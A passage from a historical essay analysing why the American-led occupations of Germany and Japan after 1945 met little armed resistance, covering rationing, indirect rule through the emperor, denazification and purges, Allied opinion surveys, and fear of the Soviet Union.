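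Rationing also gave the occupiers little control over the countryside. Farmers grew their own food and had goods that city people were desperate to buy, so losing a ration card was little threat to them. Guerrillas usually live in the countryside because it is easier to hide and eat there. If dependence on rations had been the main reason for the lack of resistance, rural Bavaria and the Japanese mountains should have been more dangerous than Hamburg and Tokyo, but no insurgency took hold there either.

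### The exhausted peoples who fought on

Exhaustion alone does not prevent insurgency. Poland lost roughly a sixth of its pre-war population, a far larger share than Japan, yet armed groups that grew out of its wartime underground fought the new Communist government for several years after 1945. In western Ukraine, which had also suffered terribly, the Ukrainian Insurgent Army fought Soviet forces into the early 1950s, although its fighters and the villagers who fed them were as hungry and tired of war as anyone in the Ruhr.

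The Polish and Ukrainian fighters differed from the Germans and Japanese in at least two ways. They had fought underground during the war, so they already had secret organizations with hidden weapons, safe houses and years of practice. Germans and Japanese would have had to build such organizations after the defeat, when they had the least time and food to spare. The Poles and Ukrainians were also fighting for national independence, which the war had not discredited as a cause and which they expected the Soviet Union to deny them for good.

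Exhaustion is still part of the explanation. Scattered families, long queues and empty shops made it harder to start a new resistance movement, and would have done so most in 1945 and 1946. People who already had a movement, or who believed that surrender meant losing their country, faced similar hardship and fought anyway. Among Germans, those under Soviet rule had the strongest reason to fear for their country, and they were hungry too.

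## Military government in Germany, rule through the emperor in Japan, and the purges

A new resistance movement in 1945 would have needed leaders, most likely army officers, party officials, police chiefs and nationalist politicians. The occupiers needed many of the same people to run the railways, waterworks and ration offices. In Germany the Americans took over the government and looked for new people to staff it. In Japan they kept the existing government, with the emperor at its head, and gave it orders. In both countries they also removed people from public posts for their part in the old regime, though these purges grew milder with time.

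### American officers in German towns

Military government detachments, small teams of American officers and enlisted men, followed the fighting troops into Germany. Each took charge of a town or rural district and began by posting notices. In *Proclamation No. 1*, Eisenhower announced, "We come as conquerors, but not as oppressors," and promised to dissolve the Nazi Party and abolish its discriminatory laws. The detachment then collected weapons, closed the courts and schools, and appointed a mayor if the Nazi one had fled or had to be removed. A later proclamation by the U.S. Military Government required everyone in the American zone to obey its orders "immediately and without question".

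The officers worked under a directive that historians call JCS 1067, issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. The U.S. State Department's *Directive to the Commander-in-Chief of the United States Forces of Occupation* (1945), dated 10 May, rescinded an earlier JCS 1067 but is known by the same name. The U.S. government did not publish it until 17 October, when it appeared as *Directive to Commander in Chief of United States Forces of Occupation* (1945) with a note on its purpose. Eisenhower was to follow it in the American zone and to press the other three powers to adopt the same policies.

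The directive required Eisenhower to treat Germany as a defeated enemy and keep his troops at a distance from the population. He had to remove everyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi from public office and from important posts in business. He could revive the economy only as far as necessary to prevent disease and unrest serious enough to endanger his forces. Commanders could use that exception to justify importing food.

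Under these rules, military government officers had trouble finding mayors. Rebecca Boehling, who examines three cities in the American zone in the collection edited by Giles, finds that the Americans were unsophisticated in choosing people and that much depended on the personality of the officer in charge. In Stuttgart, church leaders persuaded the Americans to keep left-wing anti-Nazis out of local government. Elsewhere, anti-Nazi groups were better organized and presented their own list of candidates.

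According to Giles, clergymen escaped the purge, and the Americans offered them posts in the new administration, which quickly raised their standing. The churches were the largest German organizations to survive the collapse and had a meeting place in every village, so an underground would have found them useful. But church leaders had more to gain by advising the Americans, who listened to them, than by supporting resistance.

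The Americans soon handed the daily work of government to Germans. In 1945 they set up governments in the three states of their zone, Bavaria, Hesse and Württemberg-Baden, and in January 1946 they held elections in the smaller communities. The local military government detachments turned to observing and advising. General Lucius Clay, who ran the military government, wanted Germans to take responsibility, and he was losing his own staff as the army went home. Germans with complaints about housing or rations now usually took them to German officials, who could blame the Americans but also had to keep the town running.

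### Orders to the Japanese cabinet

On the day of the surrender ceremony, MacArthur's staff had proclamations ready that would have imposed military government on Japan as well. The next morning the foreign minister, Mamoru Shigemitsu, asked MacArthur to withdraw them, arguing that the Japanese government would carry out his wishes and that bypassing it would cause confusion. MacArthur agreed.

Washington confirmed the arrangement on 6 September. Under the U.S. State Department's *Instructions to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur* (1945), the emperor and the government kept their authority but were subordinate to MacArthur. He was to work through them as long as the results were satisfactory. Otherwise, he could act directly, by force if necessary. He was not to discuss the extent of his powers with the Japanese.

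Sections of SCAP headquarters sent orders to a liaison office that the Japanese government had set up. The office passed them to the ministry concerned, which passed them to the prefectural governors and the police. American teams in the prefectures checked the results and reported problems to their superiors, but did not normally command the governors. In December 1945, according to Papers Past's *MacArthur's Decision*, MacArthur reminded his commanders to give the Japanese every opportunity to carry out orders without compulsion.

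The United States had practical reasons for ruling Japan through the emperor and existing institutions. In the National WWII Museum's *The Fate of Emperor Hirohito*, Richard Frank writes that the United States lacked administrators with the language and technical skills to govern Japan, and that the public's demand to bring the soldiers home ruled out enforcing reforms "at bayonet point". Barnes adds that working through existing institutions helped make the occupation legitimate in Japanese eyes. She cites the historian Laura Hein's point that many Japanese thought the victors were entitled to occupy Japan because Japan had occupied countries it defeated.

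Ministers who objected to an order could delay it, argue or resign. In late September newspapers printed a photograph of MacArthur, without a tie and with his hands on his hips, towering over the emperor in formal dress. The Home Ministry tried to suppress it, but SCAP overruled the ministry. On 4 October SCAP ordered the government to free political prisoners and abolish the political police. Prince Higashikuni's cabinet resigned in protest the next day, and a new cabinet under Kijuro Shidehara carried out the order. Because indirect rule let officials soften the occupation from within the government, they had less reason to fight it.

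### Why the emperor stayed

When Japan surrendered, the American government had not decided whether to keep the emperor. According to Frank, one camp in Washington believed that only the emperor could get the armed forces to comply, and that deposing him might embitter the public and later help a vengeful regime to power. The other believed that militarism was bound up with the imperial system and would return if the system survived.

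Frank denies that the United States ever promised to keep the emperor. Early in the occupation, Japanese officials argued that the surrender was a contract with conditions, and MacArthur's headquarters told them flatly that it was unconditional. The instructions of 6 September also treated it as unconditional. Frank's claim is compatible with Shuster and Shimodaira's view that the Allies in effect compromised. The Allies never bound themselves to keep the emperor, but they let him issue the surrender order and went on using him, from which Japanese leaders could infer that he would stay.

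American opinion was hostile to Hirohito. In September 1945 the Senate asked President Truman to have him arrested, according to Yun's *Emperor Hirohito's New Clothes*, a student essay that collects many of the documents. Senator Richard Russell called the emperor the "head and heart of Japanese imperialism".

On 29 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent MacArthur a secret message about Hirohito himself rather than the imperial institution. The government's position was that Hirohito was "not immune from arrest, trial and punishment". MacArthur should assume that the question of a trial would come up once the occupation could manage without him. He was to collect evidence in secret, and Washington would welcome his comments on how a decision might affect his mission. The blogger dancept1 (2021) transcribes the message in *General MacArthur's report, concerning exemption of the Emperor from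 War Criminals*.

MacArthur replied on 25 January 1946. According to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries* (2003), he reported that there was no evidence of war crimes by the emperor and warned that charging him would throw Japan into confusion and require a longer occupation with more soldiers and civilian staff. Yun quotes the reply: "Destroy him and the nation will disintegrate." Time's *Historical Notes* reports that MacArthur later recalled, at a reunion, that a trial and execution would have required "an additional million troops". He remembered opposing a Russian plan, although the inquiry had come from his own government.

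### Was the warning analysis or advocacy?

Frank calls the telegram a "whitewash" based on an investigation that never took place. In his account, MacArthur had decided well before the surrender to use the emperor as a "wedge" by blaming the war on militarists who had betrayed him and then having him lead the people into peace and reform.

Brigadier General Bonner Fellers, who handled relations with the imperial household for MacArthur, was working to the same end. Far Outliers' *Bonner F. Fellers, Hirohito's Guardian General* (2005) quotes Herbert Bix's biography of the emperor. Bix writes that prosecutors preparing the war crimes trials heard nearly the same account from all the accused leaders, in which the emperor had heroically ended the war on his own. Bix thinks Fellers inadvertently helped bring this about. Willamette University's *Bix on the Monolgues and Hirohito's War Responsibility*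 describes sessions in which the emperor and his subordinates rehearsed answers to questions MacArthur might ask him.

MacArthur also had a reason to exaggerate how much he needed the emperor. The November message made a trial of the emperor depend on that need, so admitting that he could manage without him would have made a trial more likely. Washington had few independent ways to check his answer. Barnes notes that MacArthur's headquarters restricted direct communication between its Diplomatic Section and the State Department.

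The figure of a million is hard to reconcile with his earlier plans, which called for at most 600,000 men when Japan's forces were still armed. By January 1946 the troops in the home islands had handed in their weapons and gone home. Another million men would have more than tripled the largest American force ever stationed in occupied Japan.

The number makes more sense if the danger was a breakdown of government rather than a guerrilla war. If officials and police had stopped work in protest at a trial, the Americans would have had to run a country of more than 70 million people themselves, without enough Japanese speakers to do it. The telegram's reference to civilian staff fits this reading. Frank points out that MacArthur also faced the prospect of millions of famine deaths in 1946, and he thinks that keeping an emperor who could help calm disorder was "obviously prudent". The plotters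 of August 1945 had wanted to fight on to protect the throne, which suggests that a trial was more likely to provoke violence than any other step the Americans could have taken.

MacArthur's warning was therefore advocacy, though the fear behind it was plausible. It is much less useful for judging the risks of abdication, which would have preserved the throne for the emperor's son. Frank thinks the United States should have kept Hirohito on the throne through the first dangerous months, then made him abdicate and accept responsibility for the war. He argues that failing to hold Hirohito accountable distorted Japan's internal politics and its relations with the Asian countries it had victimized. Bix believes that sparing the emperor a trial distorted how the Japanese understood the war.

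The decision not to try the emperor took months. In April 1946, the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee set out an American position on the throne in *Treatment of the Institution of the Emperor of Japan* (1946). Later that month, Acheson's *Circular telegram* (1946) informed American diplomats that the Allied directive on war criminals ruled out action against the emperor without a special directive. In June, Joseph Keenan, the chief prosecutor in Tokyo, announced that the emperor would not be tried.

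For the first ten months of the occupation, the emperor had no official assurance that he was safe, so he had good reason to cooperate with the Americans. On New Year's Day 1946 he issued a rescript rejecting the idea that he was divine. MacArthur's press release, *Gen. MacArthur Sees Liberalism in Imperial Rescript* (U.S. Army Forces, Pacific, 1946), praised him for taking "a leading part in the democratization of his people". The public saw that the emperor was still on his throne and was cooperating with the Americans, so resisting them in his name made little sense.

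### Denazification in the American zone

Denazification was the removal, screening and punishment of Nazi Party members. The Allies began by automatically arresting people who had held certain ranks or offices, such as SS officers, Gestapo men and party leaders, whatever they had personally done. These arrests filled the internment camps in 1945. For everyone else, the Allies relied mainly on a questionnaire, the *Fragebogen*. Its 131 questions covered jobs, income, military service, membership of dozens of organizations and how the person had voted in November 1932. Anyone who wanted to keep or get a responsible job had to fill it in, and a false answer was a crime.

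American officers compared the answers on the forms with a list of categories. They normally dismissed anyone who had joined the Nazi party before May 1937, a cutoff chosen because many civil servants joined under pressure from then on. The rules grew stricter after General George Patton, who was governing Bavaria, compared the quarrel over Nazis to one between Democrats and Republicans. Eisenhower removed him from his command. In late September 1945 the military government forbade private businesses to employ party members in anything above ordinary labour. By the following spring the Americans had dismissed well over 100,000 people, and they had far too few officers to read all the forms.

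In March 1946 the Americans handed denazification over to the Germans. Under a law the state governments adopted that month, more than 500 tribunals heard the cases. Their members were local people, preferably with a record of opposing the Nazis. Every adult had to register, and about 13 million did. The tribunals could place a person in one of five classes: major offender, offender, lesser offender, follower or exonerated. Penalties ranged from years in a labour camp to a modest fine for followers.

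The accused had to disprove the charge, so they collected testimonials from priests, neighbours, employers and, where they could find them, Jews or Communists they had once helped. Germans called these letters *Persilscheine*, after a brand of washing powder. Many witnesses had to keep living near the accused, and some needed a letter themselves.

About 3.5 million of those who registered were liable to be charged. Amnesties for the young, the poor and the disabled ended about 2.5 million of these cases without a hearing. The tribunals dealt with about 950,000 others. They classed fewer than 2,000 people as major offenders and about 22,000 as offenders, together about one case in forty. About half were classed as followers, and most of the rest were lesser offenders or received an amnesty. The tribunals had begun with the simpler cases, so many serious ones were not heard until 1947 and 1948,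 when the Americans wanted to finish and the verdicts were lighter. In 1951 the West German parliament gave most dismissed civil servants a right to return to public service.

### The purge in Japan

MacArthur ordered the Japanese purge on 4 January 1946, three days after praising the emperor's New Year rescript. In the Potsdam Declaration, the Allies had promised to remove those who had misled the Japanese people into attempting world conquest. The order applied this to career officers, military police, leaders of nationalist societies and of the wartime political movement, governors of territories Japan had occupied, directors of companies involved in Japan's expansion, and any other militarist or extreme nationalist.

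People were purged solely on the basis of the positions they had held, so no trials were needed, and Japanese committees could do most of the screening under SCAP's supervision. Those purged were barred from public office but not imprisoned. Career officers lost their military pensions under a separate order. The purge affected relatively few career civil servants because the Americans relied on them to carry out their reforms.

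Before the general election of April 1946, the purge disqualified about 260 of the 274 members of parliament from the Progressive Party, the largest in the house. Ichiro Hatoyama's Liberal Party won the most seats, but in May SCAP barred him just as he was about to become prime minister, and Shigeru Yoshida took the post instead. SCAP extended the purge to business and local government in 1947.

| | Germany, American zone | Japan |
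|---|---|---|
| Test | Party membership and conduct, from a questionnaire | Position held before the surrender |
| Who decided | American officers, then German tribunals from 1946 | Japanese committees under SCAP |
| Usual penalty | Dismissal, then a fine or reclassification as a follower | Exclusion from public office |
| Old head of state | Dead, and his successor under arrest | Kept on the throne |
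| Way back | Amnesties, lenient verdicts, the law of 1951 | Reversal of exclusions towards the end of the occupation |

Barnes writes that purging the old elite was problematic in both countries and that the occupiers rolled it back. Hatoyama returned to politics in 1951 and became prime minister in 1954. Nobusuke Kishi, a member of the cabinet that had declared war on the United States, spent three years in an American prison without trial and became prime minister in 1957.

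### Did rigour keep the peace?

The case for rigorous purges is that they removed the people who could have organized a resistance, along with the offices, telephones and money they would have used. An interned district party leader could not hide weapons, and a dismissed police chief no longer had a police station to work from. The timing in Germany fits this argument, since the arrests and dismissals came in 1945, when an underground would have had to form.

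The purge cannot explain Japan's first four months of quiet, because MacArthur had not yet issued the order. The officers it excluded were free both before and after it, and afterwards they had plenty of free time and no career or pension. Exclusion from office can make resistance more likely by giving capable people a shared grievance, as critics of the American dismissal of Baath party members in Iraq in 2003 have argued. The same could have happened in Germany, where the Americans dismissed far more people than they interned. Many of the dismissed were educated men used to giving orders, and they had to live by manual labour among neighbours who had kept their jobs. Hardly any of them took up arms, which suggests that losing a post was not enough to turn people into guerrillas in either country.

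### Did leniency keep the peace?

The opposite view is that the occupations stayed quiet because the occupiers let most former supporters of the old regime back into ordinary life, which gave them something to lose. A German waiting for a hearing had good reason to avoid trouble because he needed his neighbours' testimonials and could not risk an arrest. Once classified as a follower, he could pay the fine and go back to work.

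The tribunals' leniency explains the lack of resistance in later years better than in the first. The tribunals started work a year after the surrender, and nobody could be sure in 1945 that they would be mild. Until they opened, Germans had seen dismissals and mass arrests, and from October 1945 they could read JCS 1067 in the newspapers. If leniency had been the main reason for the quiet, those months should have been the most violent. What little armed resistance there was did come early, but it was weak.

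The argument is stronger for Japan. Most civil servants and policemen there kept their jobs from the first day. They knew every town and could most easily have sheltered an underground, but they, like the emperor, had more to gain from the occupation's success than from its failure. The occupation owed this advantage to indirect rule, however, which was in place before the purge began and well before SCAP reversed the purge.

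Many Germans resented denazification. People with minor party records complained that it treated them as criminals, while opponents of the Nazis complained that important Nazis were escaping punishment. According to Giles, active anti-Nazis who might have led a wider reform lost that chance when they became the core of the unpopular tribunals. In 1948 Martin Niemöller, a Protestant pastor whom the Nazis had held in concentration camps, urged Christians to stop cooperating with the process. But there were only a few attacks on denazification offices and officials.

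The tribunal procedure may partly explain why resentment did not turn into organized resistance. Each person faced the tribunal alone, with a separate file and set of letters, and the quickest way to end the grievance was to win the case. Bombing the tribunal would only have delayed it. The tribunal members were also Germans, so anger at a verdict fell more on a local schoolteacher or trade unionist than on the Americans who had ordered the hearings. These reasons apply to a harsh tribunal as much as to a lenient one.

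### What two different systems can show

Western Germany was quiet without a monarch or any national government, after the Allies had arrested Hitler's successor. Japan was also quiet, though its emperor, cabinet, ministries and police all stayed in place. So a quiet occupation does not require the occupier to keep the old ruler or to dismantle the old state. The Japanese case also counts against the claim that individual screening was necessary, since the purge there judged people by category.

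The Allies may still have needed the emperor in Japan during the weeks when undefeated armies were laying down their weapons on his order. A year later, keeping him may have been merely convenient.

Comparing the American and British zones avoids some of the difficulties of comparing Germany with Japan, because the people and the defeat were the same. The British dismissed fewer officials than the Americans did, partly because they needed experienced managers in the mines and on the railways, yet the two zones were about equally quiet. Both powers, like SCAP in Japan, kept the final say but left most daily contact with the population to local officials. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a purge would have caused more unrest if foreign soldiers had done that work.

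## What Germans and Japanese told Allied survey takers

American social psychologists followed the first troops into Germany in 1945. One of their tasks was to find out how likely the population was to resist, according to *Public Opinion in Occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt 1970). Over the next four years the occupiers' interviewers questioned many thousands of Germans, and at the end of 1945 others questioned a cross-section of Japanese civilians. The answers help separate acquiescence (living under an occupation without resisting it) from conversion (giving up the beliefs that supported the old regime). Germans acquiesced in 1945, but about half of those polled in the American zone still thought years later that Nazism had been a good idea.

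### Who asked and who answered

The Secretary of War set up the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey in November 1944 to study the effects of Allied air attacks. Its staff mainly wanted to know how bombing had affected civilians' will to support the war, but they also asked about defeat and occupation. The survey published the results in *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) and *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947). The American military government in Germany (OMGUS) began its own polls in October 1945 and carried out 72 major surveys in four years.

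| | Bombing Survey, Germany | Bombing Survey, Japan | OMGUS polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June–July 1945 | November–December 1945 | October 1945–1949 |
| Sample | 3,711 civilians in 34 communities | Adult civilians in 60 places | 331 to 466 people at first, about 3,000 from April 1947 |
| Area | American, British and French zones | Most of Japan, without Hokkaido and Shikoku | American zone, later also West Berlin and Bremen |
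| Source of names | Registration and ration-card lists | Local population lists | Ration-card lists |

Ration cards made good sampling possible in a country full of refugees. Almost everyone needed a card to eat, so OMGUS could sample nearly the whole population by taking names at regular intervals from the card files. A visiting American expert called these lists a "samplers' paradise". In January 1946, OMGUS used its polls to forecast turnout in the first local elections more accurately than any other official source.

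Few of the people interviewed were young men. In the German towns that the Bombing Survey studied, men made up only about 28 per cent of residents aged 20 to 45. In Japan the Survey left out everyone who had served in the army during the war, and warned that this removed "a vigorous, young, male segment of the nation". The surveys are therefore a better guide to the people guerrillas would have had to hide among than to the men most able to become guerrillas.

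### Expecting the worst

In June 1945, a 21-year-old stenographer in Bremen told an interviewer that she had expected the Allies to take away all men up to the age of 65 and make everyone else break stones and clear rubble like slaves. She had expected to be allowed outdoors for two or three hours a day, and she had feared rape and hunger. Instead, she said, she had had no trouble with the soldiers, and the air raids had stopped.

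In Germany 65 per cent of those interviewed in June found the occupation better than they had expected and 11 per cent found it worse. In Japan about two-thirds said that during the war they had expected brutality, enslavement, starvation or something similar if Japan lost, and only 4 per cent had expected decent treatment. One Japanese man had been ready to kill his wife and children before the Americans could. Wartime propaganda had spread such fears to make people fight harder, and after the surrender those fears made an ordinary occupying army seem kind.

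Relief did not last long in Germany. In June 1945, 85 per cent of those interviewed had a favourable attitude to the occupation, but in July only 58 per cent did, and 19 per cent were unfavourable. The July interviews were with different people, so some of the fall may reflect differences between towns. But the reasons people gave also changed. Fewer mentioned the end of the bombing, and more complained that they could not find food or work. Even in June, only 8 per cent said they were satisfied mainly because they liked the Americans.

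In November 1945, 70 per cent of people in the American zone thought the United States had helped rather than hindered reconstruction. The figure fell to 44 per cent by September 1946 and recovered to 63 per cent by August 1948. The few armed attacks in Germany became rarer during these years, even while approval was falling, so what kept Germans from taking up arms did not depend on their being pleased with the Americans.

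### Shame and anger at defeat

The Japanese survey has more detail on how people felt when the war ended. Thirty per cent remembered regret, misery or disappointment, 23 per cent surprise or bewilderment, 22 per cent relief or happiness, and 13 per cent worry about how the occupiers would treat them. People could give more than one answer, and they were recalling feelings from three months earlier. One woman said she and her daughter cried for a long time after the emperor's broadcast, and that she then spent the rest of the day in bed.

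The Japanese more often blamed their own leaders than the Americans for the air raids. Even in and around Hiroshima and Nagasaki, fewer than one in five expressed hatred of the Americans for using the atomic bomb. In Germany, the Bombing Survey likewise found that anger over the bombing tended to turn against the Nazi regime, which had started the air war and could not stop the raids.

In a spring 1946 poll, 62 per cent of people in the American zone did not regard the occupation as a national humiliation and 30 per cent did. A longer series of surveys, which OMGUS summarized in 1947, put the figures at about 55 and 35 per cent. The historian Konrad Jarausch, in the collection that Giles edited, writes that most older Germans remember 1945 mainly for what they lost, while a large minority remember it with gratitude. These findings need not conflict, since a family could mourn a son and a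 burnt-out home without feeling insulted by the presence of American soldiers.

Germans did not expect the American soldiers to leave soon. Among those willing to guess in April 1946, two-thirds thought the occupation would last at least ten years, and only one in nine thought it would end within three. These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that Germans kept the peace because they expected the Americans to leave quickly.

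### Opinions of the soldiers

When the Bombing Survey asked Japanese people how the occupation's policies were working out, 70 per cent were satisfied and 1 per cent dissatisfied. Most answered by describing how the soldiers behaved, because few knew much about the policies. They were impressed that Americans gave up their seats to women and tried not to splash pedestrians. One man was pulling a cart along a narrow street when an American truck came towards him. The soldiers got out, lifted his cart past the truck and said goodbye with a smile, which moved him to tears.

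Germans were more critical. In November 1947, 30 per cent of people in the American zone thought the soldiers were enriching themselves through barter, 36 per cent had heard of soldiers wasting or destroying food, and 13 per cent reported an unpleasant experience with an American. Yet 74 per cent said they would not object if a young woman in their family or circle went out with an American. These answers are milder than the resentment a British adviser reported in early 1946. He may have heard mostly from Germans who often dealt with Americans. People who knew Americans were on average 13 percentage points more likely to report something bad about them, and in 1946 only about one person in seven knew an American soldier well or fairly well.

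### "A good idea badly carried out"

From November 1945 OMGUS repeatedly asked Germans, "Was National Socialism a bad idea, or a good idea badly carried out?" In eleven surveys up to December 1946, an average of 47 per cent chose the second answer, 41 per cent called it a bad idea and 12 per cent had no opinion. OMGUS reported that the share who called it a good idea rose to an average of 52 per cent in 1947. According to *German View of Nazi-ism*, a newspaper report from June 1949, that share was still growing.

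The view that National Socialism was a good idea badly carried out was most common among the young. In August 1947, OMGUS found that 68 per cent of people under 30 held it, compared with 60 per cent of those with only eight years of schooling. By region, the figure ranged from 50 per cent in Bavaria to 62 per cent in West Berlin. The Germans of the best age to fight an insurgency were therefore also the most sympathetic to the old ideology.

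People could call Nazism a good idea without wanting it back. The question offered only two judgements, and someone who remembered finding work in the 1930s might have picked the milder one while blaming Hitler for the war. Former party members also had a reason to prefer an answer that excused them for joining. But even on a generous reading, a great many people had not rejected Nazism on principle. About 13 million adults registered for denazification in the American zone, and 47 per cent of them would be roughly six million.

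These six million people mounted no insurgency, so the lack of resistance cannot have depended on their giving up their old beliefs. Nor can the Allies' efforts to re-educate the Germans explain it, since sympathy for National Socialism was slightly higher in 1947 than in 1946. The stenographer in Bremen, for example, was content under the occupation, but she also told the interviewer that during the war she had had "absolute confidence in the Fuehrer", and she thought her family would have been better off if Germany had won.

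### Keeping the emperor

Most Japanese civilians also wanted to keep the emperor, a central part of the old order. Interviewers for the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey asked what changes should occur in Japan and then, "What about the Emperor?" Sixty-two per cent wanted to keep him and 3 per cent wanted to be rid of him. The others felt sorry for him, did not care, or would not or could not give an opinion. One young woman wept and could not go on with the interview. According to the survey's summary report on the Pacific war, most people also thought Japan's greatest wartime strength had been its people's willingness to sacrifice themselves for the emperor or the country.

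Opinion had shifted on other questions. When the interviewers asked what should change, 22 per cent said that Japan should become peaceful and end military rule, 20 per cent wanted more democracy, and 5 per cent wanted the country to be as it had been before the war. The Bombing Survey warned that few people had a clear idea of what democracy was. Many Japanese had turned against the militarists but remained devoted to the emperor, who supported the occupation after August 1945. Germany had no living leader who could draw on old loyalties to persuade people to obey the Allies.

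These answers came a few weeks before MacArthur warned Washington that Japan would disintegrate if the Allies destroyed the emperor. They support his view that a trial would have been very unpopular, but nobody asked the respondents what they would do if one took place. The Bombing Survey explained that it used "the Emperor" to mean the imperial institution rather than Hirohito himself, so the 62 per cent figure does not show that people would have opposed his abdication in favour of his son.

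A physician in Hiroshima gave the clearest account of acquiescence, telling his interviewer that the Japanese would normally think of revenge in such a situation, but that after the surrender they could see how much more powerful America was. When asked whether revenge had seemed impractical, he replied, "I mean it was impossible." He had not come to think revenge was wrong. If he spoke for many others, their restraint might have weakened once the Americans looked weaker, although he also said people had suffered enough and wanted a happy life.

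### When the occupier asks the questions

People had good reasons to be careful in these interviews. The Americans controlled their food supply and decided who could hold an important job. In Germany the Bombing Survey used teachers, rationing officials and policemen to arrange the interviews. OMGUS interviewers promised anonymity but said they worked for the military government. Hardly anyone refused, which made the sample nearly complete, but some people may have agreed only because they did not dare refuse.

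In November 1948, the American military government (OMGUS) tested whether West Berliners' answers to surveys depended on who was asking. One group of interviewers said they came from the military government, another said they came from a German opinion institute, and each put the same questions to a separate sample. On a third of the questions, the answers differed by more than chance would explain, by up to 17.1 percentage points. The differences were largest on American prestige and smaller on militarism and National Socialism. Leo Crespi, who ran the polls, suggested allowing a margin of ten points on such topics.

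With that margin, the 62 to 30 majority who did not feel humiliated becomes 52 to 40, and the later 55 to 35 majority becomes a tie. So the polls are good evidence that Germans were divided about the occupation, but weaker evidence that most accepted it without shame. The margin matters less for National Socialism, because Germans speaking to the military government had more reason to hide Nazi sympathies than to invent them. Those sympathies were probably at least as common as the polls suggest. The Berlin test took place during the Soviet blockade, when West Berliners had special reasons to like the Americans, and it could not measure how frightened people had been in 1945.

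The Japanese figures are more doubtful. The Bombing Survey conceded that its respondents probably aimed to please, though it argued that most of its questions had no answer that would obviously please Americans more than another. The question about the occupation was an exception. More than 80 per cent of respondents described their living conditions as bad, yet only 1 per cent told an American interviewer that they were dissatisfied with the occupation. The Bombing Survey thought that politeness and fear of reprisal might explain part of the result, but that much of the goodwill was genuine. It warned that the same feelings could turn against the Americans if the food shortage continued.

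### What a sample cannot find

Polls would have been a poor way to count potential guerrillas even if everyone had answered honestly. If one adult in a thousand in the American zone had been ready to fight, that would have been about 13,000 people, enough to cause the occupiers serious trouble. A poll of 3,000 people would on average have reached three of them, and about one such poll in twenty would have reached none. The early polls of about 400 people would have reached none two times out of three. Any guerrillas the interviewers reached would have lied. None of the 194 OMGUS reports that Merritt and Merritt list mentions resistance or sabotage in its title.

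An insurgency also needs many people willing to shelter its fighters, or at least not report them, and polls are better at measuring this. If most Germans had told interviewers that the occupation was a humiliation and that the soldiers were brutes, guerrillas could have expected plenty of help. The answers suggest that they would have found much less. But a national average can hide a hostile district. By 1947 OMGUS was interviewing about twelve people in each community it visited, too few to show whether a particular valley would protect saboteurs. A person's opinion of the Americans also doesn't settle whether he would report a neighbour's son to them.

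People's actions, such as reporting Werwolf saboteurs, are better evidence on that point. Moore quotes Ziemke's remark that minor sabotage would have been "child's play" but did not happen because people were interested only in looking out for themselves. The polls also showed this concern with their own welfare. In both countries, food was the most common complaint among people unhappy under the occupation. Contented people in Japan most often mentioned the end of the air raids, while those in Germany also gave personal freedom and having work as main reasons.

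## Fear of the Soviet Union and the return of self-government, 1945–1955

The people who answered these surveys mostly wanted food, work and an end to the bombing. That might explain why they tolerated foreign soldiers for a year or two, but the Western occupations lasted almost seven years in Japan and ten in Germany. Edelstein argues that populations grow more impatient the longer an occupation lasts, and that even a small nationalist minority can make it too difficult to continue. He thinks Germans and Japanese accepted long occupations partly because the Americans protected them from the Soviet Union and partly because they believed the Americans would hand their countries back.

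### A shared enemy

In Edelstein's account, a threat from outside makes an occupied people "suppress its nationalist instincts in exchange for protection". This happens only if the occupier and the occupied fear the same threat. The British in nineteenth-century Egypt feared the French, for example, but the Egyptians wanted to be rid of all Europeans.

*An Occupation with Democratization* (Mathewson 2013) compares Germany after each world war with Japan and southern Korea. Mathewson finds that democracies set up by an occupier are more likely to last when they face an external threat and the occupier credibly protects them from it. But he follows West Germany to 1975 and Japan to 1972, and the survival of their democracies over those decades is weak evidence of why former soldiers did not shoot at Americans in 1945.

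### The flight west and the first two years

Germans feared the Soviet army before the occupation began, and millions fled westward after its offensive of January 1945. In his *Stuttgart Speech* (1946), James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, recalled hearing at the Potsdam Conference that Germans were fleeing in large numbers from the areas that Soviet and Polish armies held. But the number of refugees overstates how many people chose the West, because Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary also expelled Germans.

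In the summer of 1945, Germans who feared the Russians had reason not to drive the Americans out, but little reason to think that the Americans would fight for them. The Americans and Soviets were still allies. Early in July the Americans withdrew from Thuringia and other parts of central Germany that they had conquered, and let the Soviet army take over, as the agreement on zones required. Protection from the Russians was not among the main reasons that contented Germans gave interviewers that summer.

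American policy changed more slowly than German fears. JCS 1067, the directive under which the Americans treated Germany as a defeated enemy, stayed in force until mid-1947. But Byrnes had already said in the autumn of 1946 that the aim was to win the German people in "a battle between us and Russia over minds", according to Nuremberg Media's *Reaffirmation of US Policy Regarding Germany* (2021).

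Having a common enemy in the Soviet Union did not seem to make the Americans popular in Germany at first. In May 1947, after relations between Washington and Moscow had been getting worse for a year, American intelligence analysts reported growing nationalism, more hostility to the American presence and more contempt for Germans who worked for the US military. The political scientist Cora Goldstein cites their report in *The Afghanistan Experience* (2012), which compares Afghanistan with Germany and Japan. Food was very short that spring, which may explain much of the anger.

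Goldstein finds Edelstein's explanation plausible but puts more weight on the scale of the defeat, which she thinks left Germans and Japanese in a state of "psychological paralysis". Her explanation fits 1945 better than Edelstein's because the defeat had already happened, while American protection was still uncertain. It fits less well in the early 1950s, when both countries were recovering and people had the strength to object.

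### The Berlin airlift

The best evidence that Germans valued American protection comes from Berlin. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western part of the city. American and British aircraft flew in food and coal for more than two million people until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

John McCloy, the senior American official in West Germany from 1949 to 1952, recalled that it was "almost a delight" to visit Berlin, "where we could do no wrong". In the American zone, he said, "we were apt to be criticized". Edelstein infers that people welcomed the Americans most where the Soviet threat was closest.

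McCloy's comparison is good evidence that fear made the occupiers welcome. It does not show that fear prevented attacks on them, because the American zone, where people criticized the occupiers, had no insurgency either. Berliners had also just spent a year living on supplies flown in by the Americans and British, so they had more than protection to be grateful for. The blockade began three years into the occupation, so it cannot explain why Germans had not resisted before then.

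### Stalin's request for Hokkaido

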